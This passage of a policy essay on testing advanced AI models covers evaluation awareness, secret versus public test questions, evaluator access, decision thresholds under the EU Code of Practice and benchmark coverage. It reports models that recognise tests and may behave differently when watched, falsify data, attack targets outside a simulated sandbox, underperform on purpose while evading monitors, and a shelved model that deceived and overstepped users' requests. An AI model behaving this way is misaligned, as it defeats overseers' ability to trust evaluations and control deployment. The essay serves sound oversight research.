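Fixing a fault that a test has found is good practice, but it makes the same test less informative the next time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a recent example. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. This is an improvement on those requests, but to find out whether the repair extends further,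 testers would need requests that OpenAI had no chance to learn from. OpenAI took a similar approach when it tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Half the prompts came from an automated attacker that it had not used to generate training data.

### Evaluation awareness

In October 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. Models have since come to recognise tests often enough to undermine whole evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, spent three days testing GPT-6 Astra before its release. In one task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100.

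According to OpenAI's system card, in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated. GPT-5.5, an older model, did so in 27.7% at the high setting. Apollo concluded that, because of this awareness and the short testing period, Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

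Suppose a model behaves well in all 300 runs of a test. If it treated every run as real, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 1%. But if it always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the runs in which it did not recognise the test are informative. With 150 such runs, the upper limit is 2%, and with 15 it is about 18%. Testers can't discard the other runs because they don't know which ones they are. The published percentages count only test awareness that the model puts into words, and Astra writes shorter reasoning than its predecessor. The AI newsletter Transformer observed that it is hard to know whether Astra is safe or just recognised that someone was grading it.

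In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz discusses the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026. They include more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The new model performed about as well as the old one on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

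A model that recognises a test may change its behaviour, but it does not always do so. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's programming tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer. Stated awareness therefore does not explain Astra's advantage, though unstated awareness still could.

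Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes pointed out real flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nobody can be hurt, the test overstates the danger. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

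If every developer knew a compulsory test in advance, models would find it unusually easy to recognise. Official guidance, company reports and online discussions would describe the test, and later models would learn from those descriptions in training. OpenAI accepts that when a model reasons about how it is being graded, testers can treat the test much like a contaminated one. After a few years, a pass on a fixed test of behaviour might show only that the model behaves well on that test.

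Capability tests lose less validity when a model recognises them, because recognising a test does not give a model the skill to break into a network. Low scores are still open to doubt, because a model may underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, the model seemed able to do so without alerting monitors built to catch this. This is evidence that the model can underperform, but much weaker evidence that it does so without being told to.

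### How far the Volkswagen comparison goes

Car regulators have dealt with a similar problem. Laboratories ran the official emissions test on rollers, with the same speeds in the same order every time. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that recognised the test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. From 2017, the EU required a road test as well as the laboratory test.

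Like Volkswagen's cars, a model can behave differently in a predictable test and in use, and the remedy is to measure it in use as well. However, Volkswagen's engineers programmed the difference deliberately, so investigators could look for the code and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. A model can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it, and no single line of code causes the behaviour.

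A diesel car also pollutes on every journey, so a few hours on the road are enough to catch it. But a model's most dangerous behaviour might occur once in a million conversations, or only when it has an opportunity that no tester could safely provide. The Volkswagen comparison fits the ranking tool much better, because the tool makes the same kind of decision every day and employers hold records of its shortlists. A provider that made the tool behave differently for inspectors would be doing what Volkswagen did.

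### What the remedies cost

A public body could keep the test questions secret. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that private questions or answers reduce the risk of contamination. But if the developer runs the model, the questions pass through its servers. The public body would have to run its own copy of the model, which requires strong security, or rely on an enforceable promise that the developer will not keep the questions. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions. After the faulty marking in SWE-bench Verified, developers could reasonably demand an appeal to independent experts who are allowed to read the disputed items.

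Keeping a test private does little to prevent saturation, because a model that can do a task will do it whether or not it has seen the task before. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, as one would expect, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to settle the matter.

Replacing questions regularly helps against contamination and optimisation, as long as each version is equally hard. The public body can check this by running the same older models on both versions. If they average 60% on the old version and 54% on the new one, the new one is about six points harder for them, and a threshold of 70% should fall to about 64%. This adjustment assumes that newer models' scores would drop by the same amount. The body also has to keep older models running after their developers withdraw them. Writing questions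 is affordable, but replacing a third of the 12 simulated networks in the cyber suite every six months would mean building eight new ones a year.

An expiry date prevents a test from staying in use merely because nobody has replaced it. Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding when a benchmark is designed what will lead to its revision or retirement. A test may still expire before its successor is ready. In that case, a regulator could continue to require further testing after a high score on the expired test, but no longer accept a low score as a reason to skip it.

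Unannounced tests are the closest equivalent to measuring cars on the road. An authority could subscribe to the ranking tool as an ordinary employer and submit its own CVs, which would cost little. With a frontier model, the authority could test only the released version and would learn little about the model's full capabilities.

Replaying real tasks, as OpenAI did with its staff's work, also makes tests harder to recognise. To check how realistic its simulation was, OpenAI showed another model pairs of real and simulated records and asked it to pick the real one. The model picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But only the developer has such records, and using customers' conversations raises privacy problems.

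### Public questions for practice, private ones for scoring

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) describes AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, as a test of how well a system resists prompts designed to elicit dangerous, illegal or undesirable behaviour. The benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazard and mixes public and private prompts to prevent gaming.

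The first full version of MLCommons's test, from December 2024, had 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half hidden. Developers can use the practice prompts to find and fix faults, while the official grade depends on the hidden ones. Grades run from "Poor" to "Excellent" and depend mostly on how a system's rate of unsafe answers compares with that of reference models. If MLCommons replaces the reference models with better ones, the test stays demanding for longer, but a "Good" from before the change no longer means the same as one from after it.

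This design can also show when a developer has tuned a system to the practice prompts. Suppose a system gives unsafe answers to 24 of 12,000 practice prompts (0.2%) and 120 of 12,000 hidden ones (1%). If the two sets are equally hard, chance could not plausibly explain the difference, and the developer has probably tuned the system to the practice set. The hidden prompts still need replacing, because a developer that submits many systems gradually learns what earns a good grade. Vanschoren warns that fixed benchmarks may also miss unforeseen harms and that expert adversaries may get round them, so he wants red-teaming and monitoring after release as well.

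### What joint testing implies for a shared protocol

Several countries can share a suite only if their laboratories get similar results from it. The Network, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, ran three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025 to work on this. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a text they supplied.

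In the second exercise, members tested two open models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu, using more than 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The strength of the safeguards varied between languages and types of harm. The reliability of the grading varied too, as automated graders and human reviewers did not always agree. Two laboratories could therefore report different failure rates for identical answers if one used a model to grade them and the other used people.

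The third exercise covered AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led those on cyber-security. Members ran tasks from public benchmarks on a mix of open and closed models, and focused more on methodological problems than on the models' scores.

A model's score can depend heavily on the software used to test it. The blogger Simon Willison noted that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's default software, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with software adapted by OpenAI, at a cost of $19,000. OpenAI's version kept the model's earlier reasoning between requests, so the model could reuse its work. Two laboratories using different software could have tested the same model on the same tasks and reported scores about 37 points apart.

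A shared protocol should therefore specify the software around the model, the languages, the grader and how people check the grader's marks. Laboratories should also regrade a sample of one another's transcripts before they pool results. None of this requires the questions to stay the same, so countries could keep a common protocol for years while replacing the questions every few months.

### A stable rule and a changing test

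Firms need to know what the law expects of them. If an authority changed its fairness test three months before the ranking tool went on sale, the firm with 60 employees might have to rebuild the tool and postpone the launch. But if the firm had the exact test a year ahead, it could optimise the tool for that test. A regulator can largely avoid both problems by announcing the abilities it will test, the format and the pass mark, while keeping the questions secret. Driving tests work in the same way, since learners know which manoeuvres they may have to perform without knowing the examiner's route.

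Where the rules are written determines how fast they can change:

| Where the test is fixed | Speed of change | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In law | About eight months for the 2026 amendment of the AI Act, from proposal to publication, and often much longer | Binding and hard to change quietly | The test is likely to wear out first |
| In a harmonised standard | Almost three and a half years for the first one under the Act | Presumption of conformity | The committee works more slowly than models improve |
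| In a regulator's guidance | Potentially weeks | The regulator can respond to a leak or a new capability | No presumption of conformity, and firms have less protection from sudden changes |

Car testing shows the risk of writing the test itself into law. The EU's old laboratory driving cycle stayed essentially the same from 1997 to 2017, which gave manufacturers two decades to learn it. But a test set only in guidance is too easy to change, since a regulator could toughen it without good reason or weaken it under pressure from industry.

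The best arrangement combines law, a standard and a regulator. The law should require developers to take the current version of the test, name the body that may change it and set minimum notice periods. The standard should define the protocol and how to compare versions. The regulator should keep the questions and publish a list of current versions with their expiry dates. It should also publish its reasons for each change, and old questions once they are out of use and safe to release.

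Different tests need different timetables. For frontier models, a review every six months would match the experience with ARC-AGI-3 and the Code's schedule for updating reports on the most capable models. The ranking tool's test can change less often. The main danger there is that providers tune their tools to familiar CVs, so a new set each year should be enough. If questions leak, the regulator should replace them at once. It could give developers 12 months' notice of a change in the pass mark, less notice if a new danger is urgent, and no notice of new questions.

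## Who runs the tests and what a result triggers

How much people trust a test result depends partly on who runs the test and acts on the score. The developer can test its own product, bring in an independent evaluator, or give a public institute access. For some products, a notified body checks the developer's file.

| Arrangement | Where it applies | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
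| The developer tests | The ranking tool, and the frontier model as a first step | Full access and knowledge of the product | The developer loses money if the result is bad |
| An independent evaluator tests | The frontier model, under the Code, with two exemptions | The evaluator has no product to sell | The developer controls access and often pays |
| A public institute tests | The frontier model, usually by agreement | The institute doesn't depend on developers for income | It usually has no power to stop a release |
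| A notified body checks the file | Some regulated products and biometric systems | An outsider must approve the product before sale | The assessor starts from what the developer wrote down |

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the firm that sells the ranking tool assesses itself. It confirms that its quality management system meets the Act, compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. The people who wrote the documentation may also carry out these checks. The firm then signs the declaration of conformity.

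A firm's assessment of its own system is a weak check, but it is tolerable for a hiring tool if authorities also run unannounced tests, so that the firm's opinion is not the only one.

The frontier model does not need to be assessed by a notified body. Its developer tests it and, if the developer has signed the Code, must normally let outsiders test it too. The Code's safety chapter covers models but not the systems built on them, so the duty to allow outside testing does not extend to the ranking tool, even if the tool runs on the same model.

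Public institutes already test frontier models. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of 2025 models lists the UK's AI Security Institute as a tester of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and its American counterpart, CAISI, as a tester of GPT-5. The British institute has no regulation to enforce, but it has hired experts from the leading developers by approaching them directly and paying well above normal government salaries. The people who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter praise this way of hiring in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and recruit in the same way.

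The Commission has the legal powers that the British institute lacks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall can work for a model that runs on the developer's servers, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

Governments can also influence a release informally. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The outside auditors that American companies promised under the White House Accord are a separate check.

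### The duty to use external evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code by Samwald and colleagues requires both the developer's own staff and independent external evaluators to test the model. The external evaluators must know the subject, have experience testing models, and be able to keep information secure. They must also be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer.

It is unclear how much a developer can pay an evaluator before the evaluator becomes dependent on it. Google DeepMind pays its external evaluators for their time, which is reasonable, since few organisations could afford to work for nothing. But an evaluator that earned 60% of its income from one developer would find it hard to report a result that might lose it the contract. The AI Office could ask evaluators to state what percentage of their income comes from the developer whose model they are testing.

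The first exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher on light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. It must also have no known differences, such as in architecture or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

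The reference model must either have gone through the Code's full risk assessment and had its Model Report delivered to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. A model that was exempted from part of the full assessment therefore apparently can't serve as the reference for the next model. This limits the accumulation of small changes that McCaslin and colleagues warn about.

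The second exemption applies if the developer looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The developer must start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption is sensible in a field with few specialists, but it is easy to abuse. A developer could offer three days of access, demand a veto over publication, and then report that nobody suitable had applied. The AI Office should ask to see the terms of the offer and the reasons for rejecting each applicant.

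Developers differ in how much control they keep over what evaluators publish. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's evaluators worked on GPT-5 under non-disclosure agreements before its release and needed approval to publish their work, and OpenAI had the final say on which excerpts appeared in its system card. Google DeepMind did not name its evaluators, and its own staff rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. The institute found no mention of external testing for the Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba models. For tests after release, the Code forbids developers to retaliate against evaluators who follow its conditions, and normally limits any delay in publishing their findings to 30 business days. Evaluators who test a model before release need similar protection, because their findings can still affect the decision to release it.

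### Why limited access causes both kinds of error

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. Evaluators with "black-box" access can only send requests and read the answers. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token, and lets evaluators train it further on their own data. "White-box" access extends to all the internal calculations.

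Limited access can hide a danger by weakening elicitation. Evaluators may be unable to switch off the filters or train the model further. Black-box testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible requests, so they may never find one that exposes the danger. Evaluators with a week mostly have to use existing tests because they don't have time to build software suited to the model or repeat a run that crashed.

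It can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose the frontier model completes a simulated break-in on the last day of testing. The evaluators have no time to repeat the run, and without the model's written reasoning they may not notice that it cheated.

A cap on requests can make a safe model look dangerous or a dangerous one look safe. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it succeeds in at least 40% of attempts at a task, and the cap allows only ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30% will look dangerous in about 35% of such tests, and one with a true rate of 50% will look safe in about 17%. With 100 attempts, each error rate falls to about 2%. Access to token probabilities can also help by reducing the number of attempts needed for the same precision.

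Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safeguards and the model's written reasoning | System prompt, available tools, safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including further training and token probabilities | Detailed methods of the internal tests | Large jumps in capability |
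| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | Release depends on the result |

One reading of the Code makes AL1 the minimum, with at least 20 business days for testing, though those who hold it accept that other readings are possible. Developers have often allowed less time. External evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. In January 2026 no developer appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had allowed more than five weeks, but it didn't name the evaluators, so nobody can check the claim with them.

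Developers have good reasons to be careful, because an evaluator could leak a way around the safeguards, carry knowledge to a competitor, or use token probabilities to infer details of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting each account to what the evaluator needs, and using the confidentiality agreements and on-site reading rooms common in other industries. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers, and it looks like the right default for a new frontier model. AL3 seems best reserved for cases where a hidden ability would change the decision, because outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on closed models when the paper appeared.

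### The Code's decision rule

The developer must define risk tiers before it can judge a result. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, each tier must be measurable and based on capabilities, though the developer may add propensities or risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the developer plans ahead for the next level of danger. The developer must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when one of its models will reach a higher tier. Tiers are compulsory for the four risks that developers must always assess. For other risks, the developer may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

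The developer then adds a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the model improving after the test, for weak elicitation and for safeguards that fail. The Code gives no formula, but the simplest version is to add the likely errors to the score. Suppose a cyber tier begins at 60% of the short hacking tasks, and the model completes 48%. After earlier releases, outsiders found ways to raise the score by as much as 10 percentage points, and the developer expects new tools to add another 5:

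adjusted score = 48 + 10 + 5 = 63%

The developer should therefore treat the model as having reached the tier, although its measured score was well below 60%.

Under Measure 4.2, the developer may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must first reduce them to an acceptable level. It can restrict access, withhold or withdraw the model, or add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. Reaching a tier does not in itself prohibit release, because better safeguards may bring the risk back down.

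A serious weakness of the rule is that the developer sets the tiers, chooses the margin and decides what is acceptable. The AI Office can question the justification, but the Code has no step where the Office approves a release. A developer that finds its model just inside a tier could argue for a smaller margin. The AI Office would be better placed to object if developers had to fix the margin before seeing the score.

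### Two triggers and two stages of testing

Vanschoren's study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre addresses the earlier decision of which models should count as posing systemic risk. He proposes a "dual trigger" that combines tests of general capability with safety benchmarks, which measure harmful behaviour directly. A model of average ability might still readily help with cyberattacks, which a test of general knowledge would not reveal. The study presents his own opinion, not the Commission's position.

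He suggests testing in two stages to limit the cost. Every general-purpose model would take a fairly cheap set of capability tests, along with efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that exceeded a threshold or showed a warning sign would go on to expensive tests of specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Models meant for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis would go on to the second stage whatever their score.

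Under the exception for high-risk fields, the second-stage tests should depend on what could go wrong in the field. Hiring is a high-risk field, for example, but a model that only ranks CVs does not need a test about pathogens.

The same two-stage design could inform decisions about release, and it resembles the layers of the cyber suite. Its main danger is that a dangerous model passes the first stage and so never takes the second. The threshold for sending a model to the second stage therefore has to be low enough that very few dangerous models are missed, even if many harmless ones are tested further.

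### Counting missed dangers and false alarms

Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and clears 90% of the rest:

missed = 10 × 0.2 = 2

wrongly flagged = 90 × 0.1 = 9

The test flags 17 models, of which 8 are dangerous, so slightly less than half of its flags are correct. It clears 83 models, 2 of which are dangerous. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous, about 7% of the test's flags would be correct. A flag is therefore a better reason to test a model further than to ban it.

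The public suffers most of the harm from a missed danger. If criminals use one of the two missed models to shut down a hospital, the patients suffer, although they had no part in the decision to release the model. The developer may lose customers or face a lawsuit, but it could hardly pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

False alarms cost the developer sales and may let a competitor overtake it. They also harm users, such as a hospital that could have used one of the nine harmless models to find flaws in its own network. But the developer feels its own losses immediately and in full, which gives it a reason to set the threshold too high.

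Lowering the threshold exchanges one error for the other. Imagine that a lower threshold would catch 95% of the dangerous models but clear only 70% of the harmless ones. Adding a second test changes the balance too, depending on how the developer combines the results:

| Rule | Dangerous models missed, out of 10 | Harmless models flagged, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 2 | 9 |
| Same test with a lower threshold | 0.5 | 27 |
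| Two tests, flag if either is positive | 0.4 | 17.1 |
| Two tests, flag only if both are positive | 3.6 | 0.9 |

The lower threshold prevents 1.5 missed dangers but causes 18 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a missed danger does more than 12 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs €50 million in delays, a missed danger would have to do more than €600 million of damage. A missed model with a one in ten chance of causing €10 billion of damage exceeds that, because its expected damage is €1 billion. Nobody knows the real figures, but a low threshold is probably justified for biological weapons and large cyberattacks.

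In this example, adding a second test produces fewer errors of both kinds than lowering the threshold. The wording of a dual trigger matters, because a rule that applies when either trigger is met misses very few dangerous models, while a rule that requires both misses more than one test alone. These figures assume that the two tests make independent mistakes, which is optimistic, because a model that deliberately underperforms on one may do so on the other.

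Testing in two stages mainly saves money. Suppose a first test costs €10,000 per model and sends 98% of the dangerous models and half the harmless ones, about 55 of 100 in all, on to the original test, which costs €500,000 per model. The total cost falls from €50 million to about €28 million. Missed dangerous models rise only from 2 to about 2.2, and false alarms fall from 9 to 4.5.

For the ranking tool, the harms from a missed bias and a false alarm are closer in size. A missed bias harms applicants, but an authority can find it in the tool's decisions and order the firm to correct it. A false alarm could bankrupt a firm with 60 employees and leave employers with human recruiters, who may discriminate more. This justifies a threshold that weighs the two errors more evenly than the one for a biological weapon, as long as someone monitors the tool after it goes on sale.

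### Two decisions in autumn 2026

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing and that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October.

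OpenAI ran those tests and made the decision itself. The public learned of the decision from a newspaper report, which the company then confirmed, and from Jain's statements to journalists. Jain said what went wrong, but outsiders can't tell whether the model narrowly failed or was far too deceptive to release without the scores and the pass mark.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's deception and overstepping, not because it was too capable. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had announced preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards and still released GPT-6 Astra in September. Since the Code makes propensities an optional part of a risk tier, a developer that used only capability tiers could have missed the reason for stopping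 GPT-6.1 Astra.

On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). The decision would then come much earlier than release. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

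In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its biology thresholds, which covers novel chemical or biological weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold, which covers weapons that are not novel, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

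Here too, the developer, Anthropic, set the threshold and decided whether its own model had crossed it. Outsiders can examine Anthropic's published reasoning, but they can hardly repeat tests whose tasks are too hazardous to publish. They therefore have to rely on evaluators or institutes with enough access to check the result.

If OpenAI was wrong to shelve its model, it lost some weeks of sales, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The public could suffer far greater harm if Anthropic was wrong to clear its own. A decision to clear a model for biological risk therefore needs stronger outside evidence than a decision to shelve one.

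The Code apparently requires no Model Report for a model that never goes on the market, so it does little to help regulators learn from shelved models. The AI Office should ask for a short report on each cancelled release, with the scores, the threshold and the names of those who decided, because models that failed are some of the best evidence of whether a threshold is set correctly.

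## Why it is difficult to agree that a suite is complete

A threshold only helps with a danger that somebody has tested for. Suppose the developer of the frontier model runs 40 tests, finds every score below its threshold, and tells the AI Office that the suite is complete. The developer could mean that the suite covers every item the law lists, every hazard now known, or every hazard there is. An official can check the suite against the law's list. Whether it covers every known hazard depends on whose list of hazards the official uses, and no amount of testing can show that it covers every hazard there is.

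### Checking a suite against the law's list

For the frontier model, the shortest list is the four risks that developers must always assess under the Code. The cyber suite covers one of them, so its coverage is 25%. If the developer adds tests for CBRN weapons, manipulation and loss of control, coverage rises to 100%, which an official could confirm in an afternoon.

It is harder to confirm that a suite covers the Code's longer lists of capabilities and propensities, because those lists are open-ended. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute text defines "including" as introducing a minimum, non-exhaustive set.

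The official also has to decide what counts as covering an item, since otherwise even ten trivial questions about viruses would count as covering biological weapons. A legal list must therefore include a minimum standard for each test as well as the subjects.

### What Bench-2-CoP counted

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, measured how well popular benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities in the Code. They read the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used, and left out those that only test coding or mathematics. They chose five:

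- MMLU, with exam questions in 57 subjects
- BBQ, which tests for social bias
- CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning
- BIG-Bench Hard, a mixture of difficult tasks
- TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions

They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions, to see whether it matched the Code better. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, 115,700 of them from MMLU.

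Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, labelled each question by which of 13 capabilities and nine propensities it tested. (The final Code lists 14 capabilities and ten propensities.) To choose and check the model, specialists in AI safety, ethics and regulation labelled 597 questions, with at least 30 from each benchmark. Gemini's labels matched theirs more closely than those of two other models did. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

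| What the questions test | Number of questions | Average share of a benchmark's relevant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (presenting false information as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
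| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

The model also labelled no questions as being about colluding or miscoordinating with other AI models. The averages weight all six benchmarks equally so that MMLU does not dominate. They add up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels.

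The large numbers make coverage look better than it is. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where the labelling treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, though it may only show a lack of knowledge. Prandi and colleagues also grouped the labels under the Code's four risks and calculated coverage of 88.2% for harmful manipulation, because they counted hallucination and bias as parts of it. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, test manipulation itself. A developer who cites the higher figure and an official who cites the lower one could therefore disagree about whether the benchmarks cover manipulation thoroughly or hardly at all.

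The validation provides little evidence about the rarest categories. If only 17 of the 194,955 questions concern CBRN capabilities, a random sample of 597 would contain 0.05 of them on average. The specialists therefore had almost no chance to check whether the model could recognise such questions. The zeros are still plausible, because people writing school exams or common-sense puzzles have no reason to ask how a model might evade its overseers.

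The choice of benchmarks limits the study more than labelling errors do. Most of the six are general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the zeros do not rule out tests of these capabilities elsewhere. Google DeepMind published tests of self-proliferation in 2024. Vanschoren lists specialised tests for all four of the Code's risks, including Meta's CyberSecEval for hacking and an OpenAI test in which one AI tries to persuade another to send it money. For loss of control, he cites METR's measurements of how long a task an AI agent can complete on its own. He thinks the tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage.

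Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission specialised and often confidential tests, but say they wanted to compare the Code with the evidence companies routinely publish. That is a fair aim. However, they go too far when they write that "we have no established methods" for detecting self-replication or automated AI research. Their results support only the narrower conclusion that a developer cannot meet the Code by reporting scores on popular general benchmarks.

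### Later surveys of safety tests

Thirteen months later, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, assembled 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks that cover all four risks, including loss of control. They do not consider their mapping definitive, because experts can reasonably disagree about which benchmark gives the best evidence for a risk.

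The researchers also tested how much the results depended on presentation by rewording each question, challenging the model's first answer and placing the request in a simulated workplace. When they counted only the worst result for each question, the scores of 18 models fell by 15 to 37 points. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 72 to 36. A suite can therefore include a test for every risk and still give the wrong impression of a model if it asks each question in only one way.

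*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 test only for risks their designers had defined in advance. Another 33 look for new examples of familiar risks, and five draw on problems known from other AI research, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. Only two look for behaviour nobody had anticipated. Just 72 of the 210 specify which risks they leave out.

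By 2026, a developer could find public tests for every risk on the Code's short list but would have much more trouble finding tests for other risks.

### Whose list of known hazards?

Evaluators can go beyond the law's list by using a catalogue of AI risks. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue written for standards committees, with its entries in the public domain so that anybody can copy them. Each entry describes a source of risk or a way to manage one, without prescribing when to use it, and the topics range from poor training data to attacks on models and effects on society.

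Gipiškis and colleagues suggest using the catalogue as a checklist, because even experienced engineers overlook things. A committee that works through the catalogue will leave out a listed hazard only by choice. But Gipiškis and colleagues warn against treating the catalogue, or any list derived from it, as exhaustive.

A catalogue of hazards is more useful for starting a suite than for measuring its coverage. Some hazards need checks other than tests of the model. One entry, for instance, concerns missing documentation when organisations share data. An auditor could find this by reading the files, but no test of the model would reveal it. The entries also differ greatly in importance and the catalogue does not rank them, so a suite that covers 95 of 100 hazards could still omit the one that might cause a pandemic.

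The percentage of hazards covered also depends on the length of the list. If a suite tests 45 hazards, it covers 90% of a list of 50, but only 45% of a list of 100 that contains the same 50. A developer therefore has a reason to prefer the shorter list. A campaign group can make any suite look inadequate by dividing broad hazards into many narrow ones.

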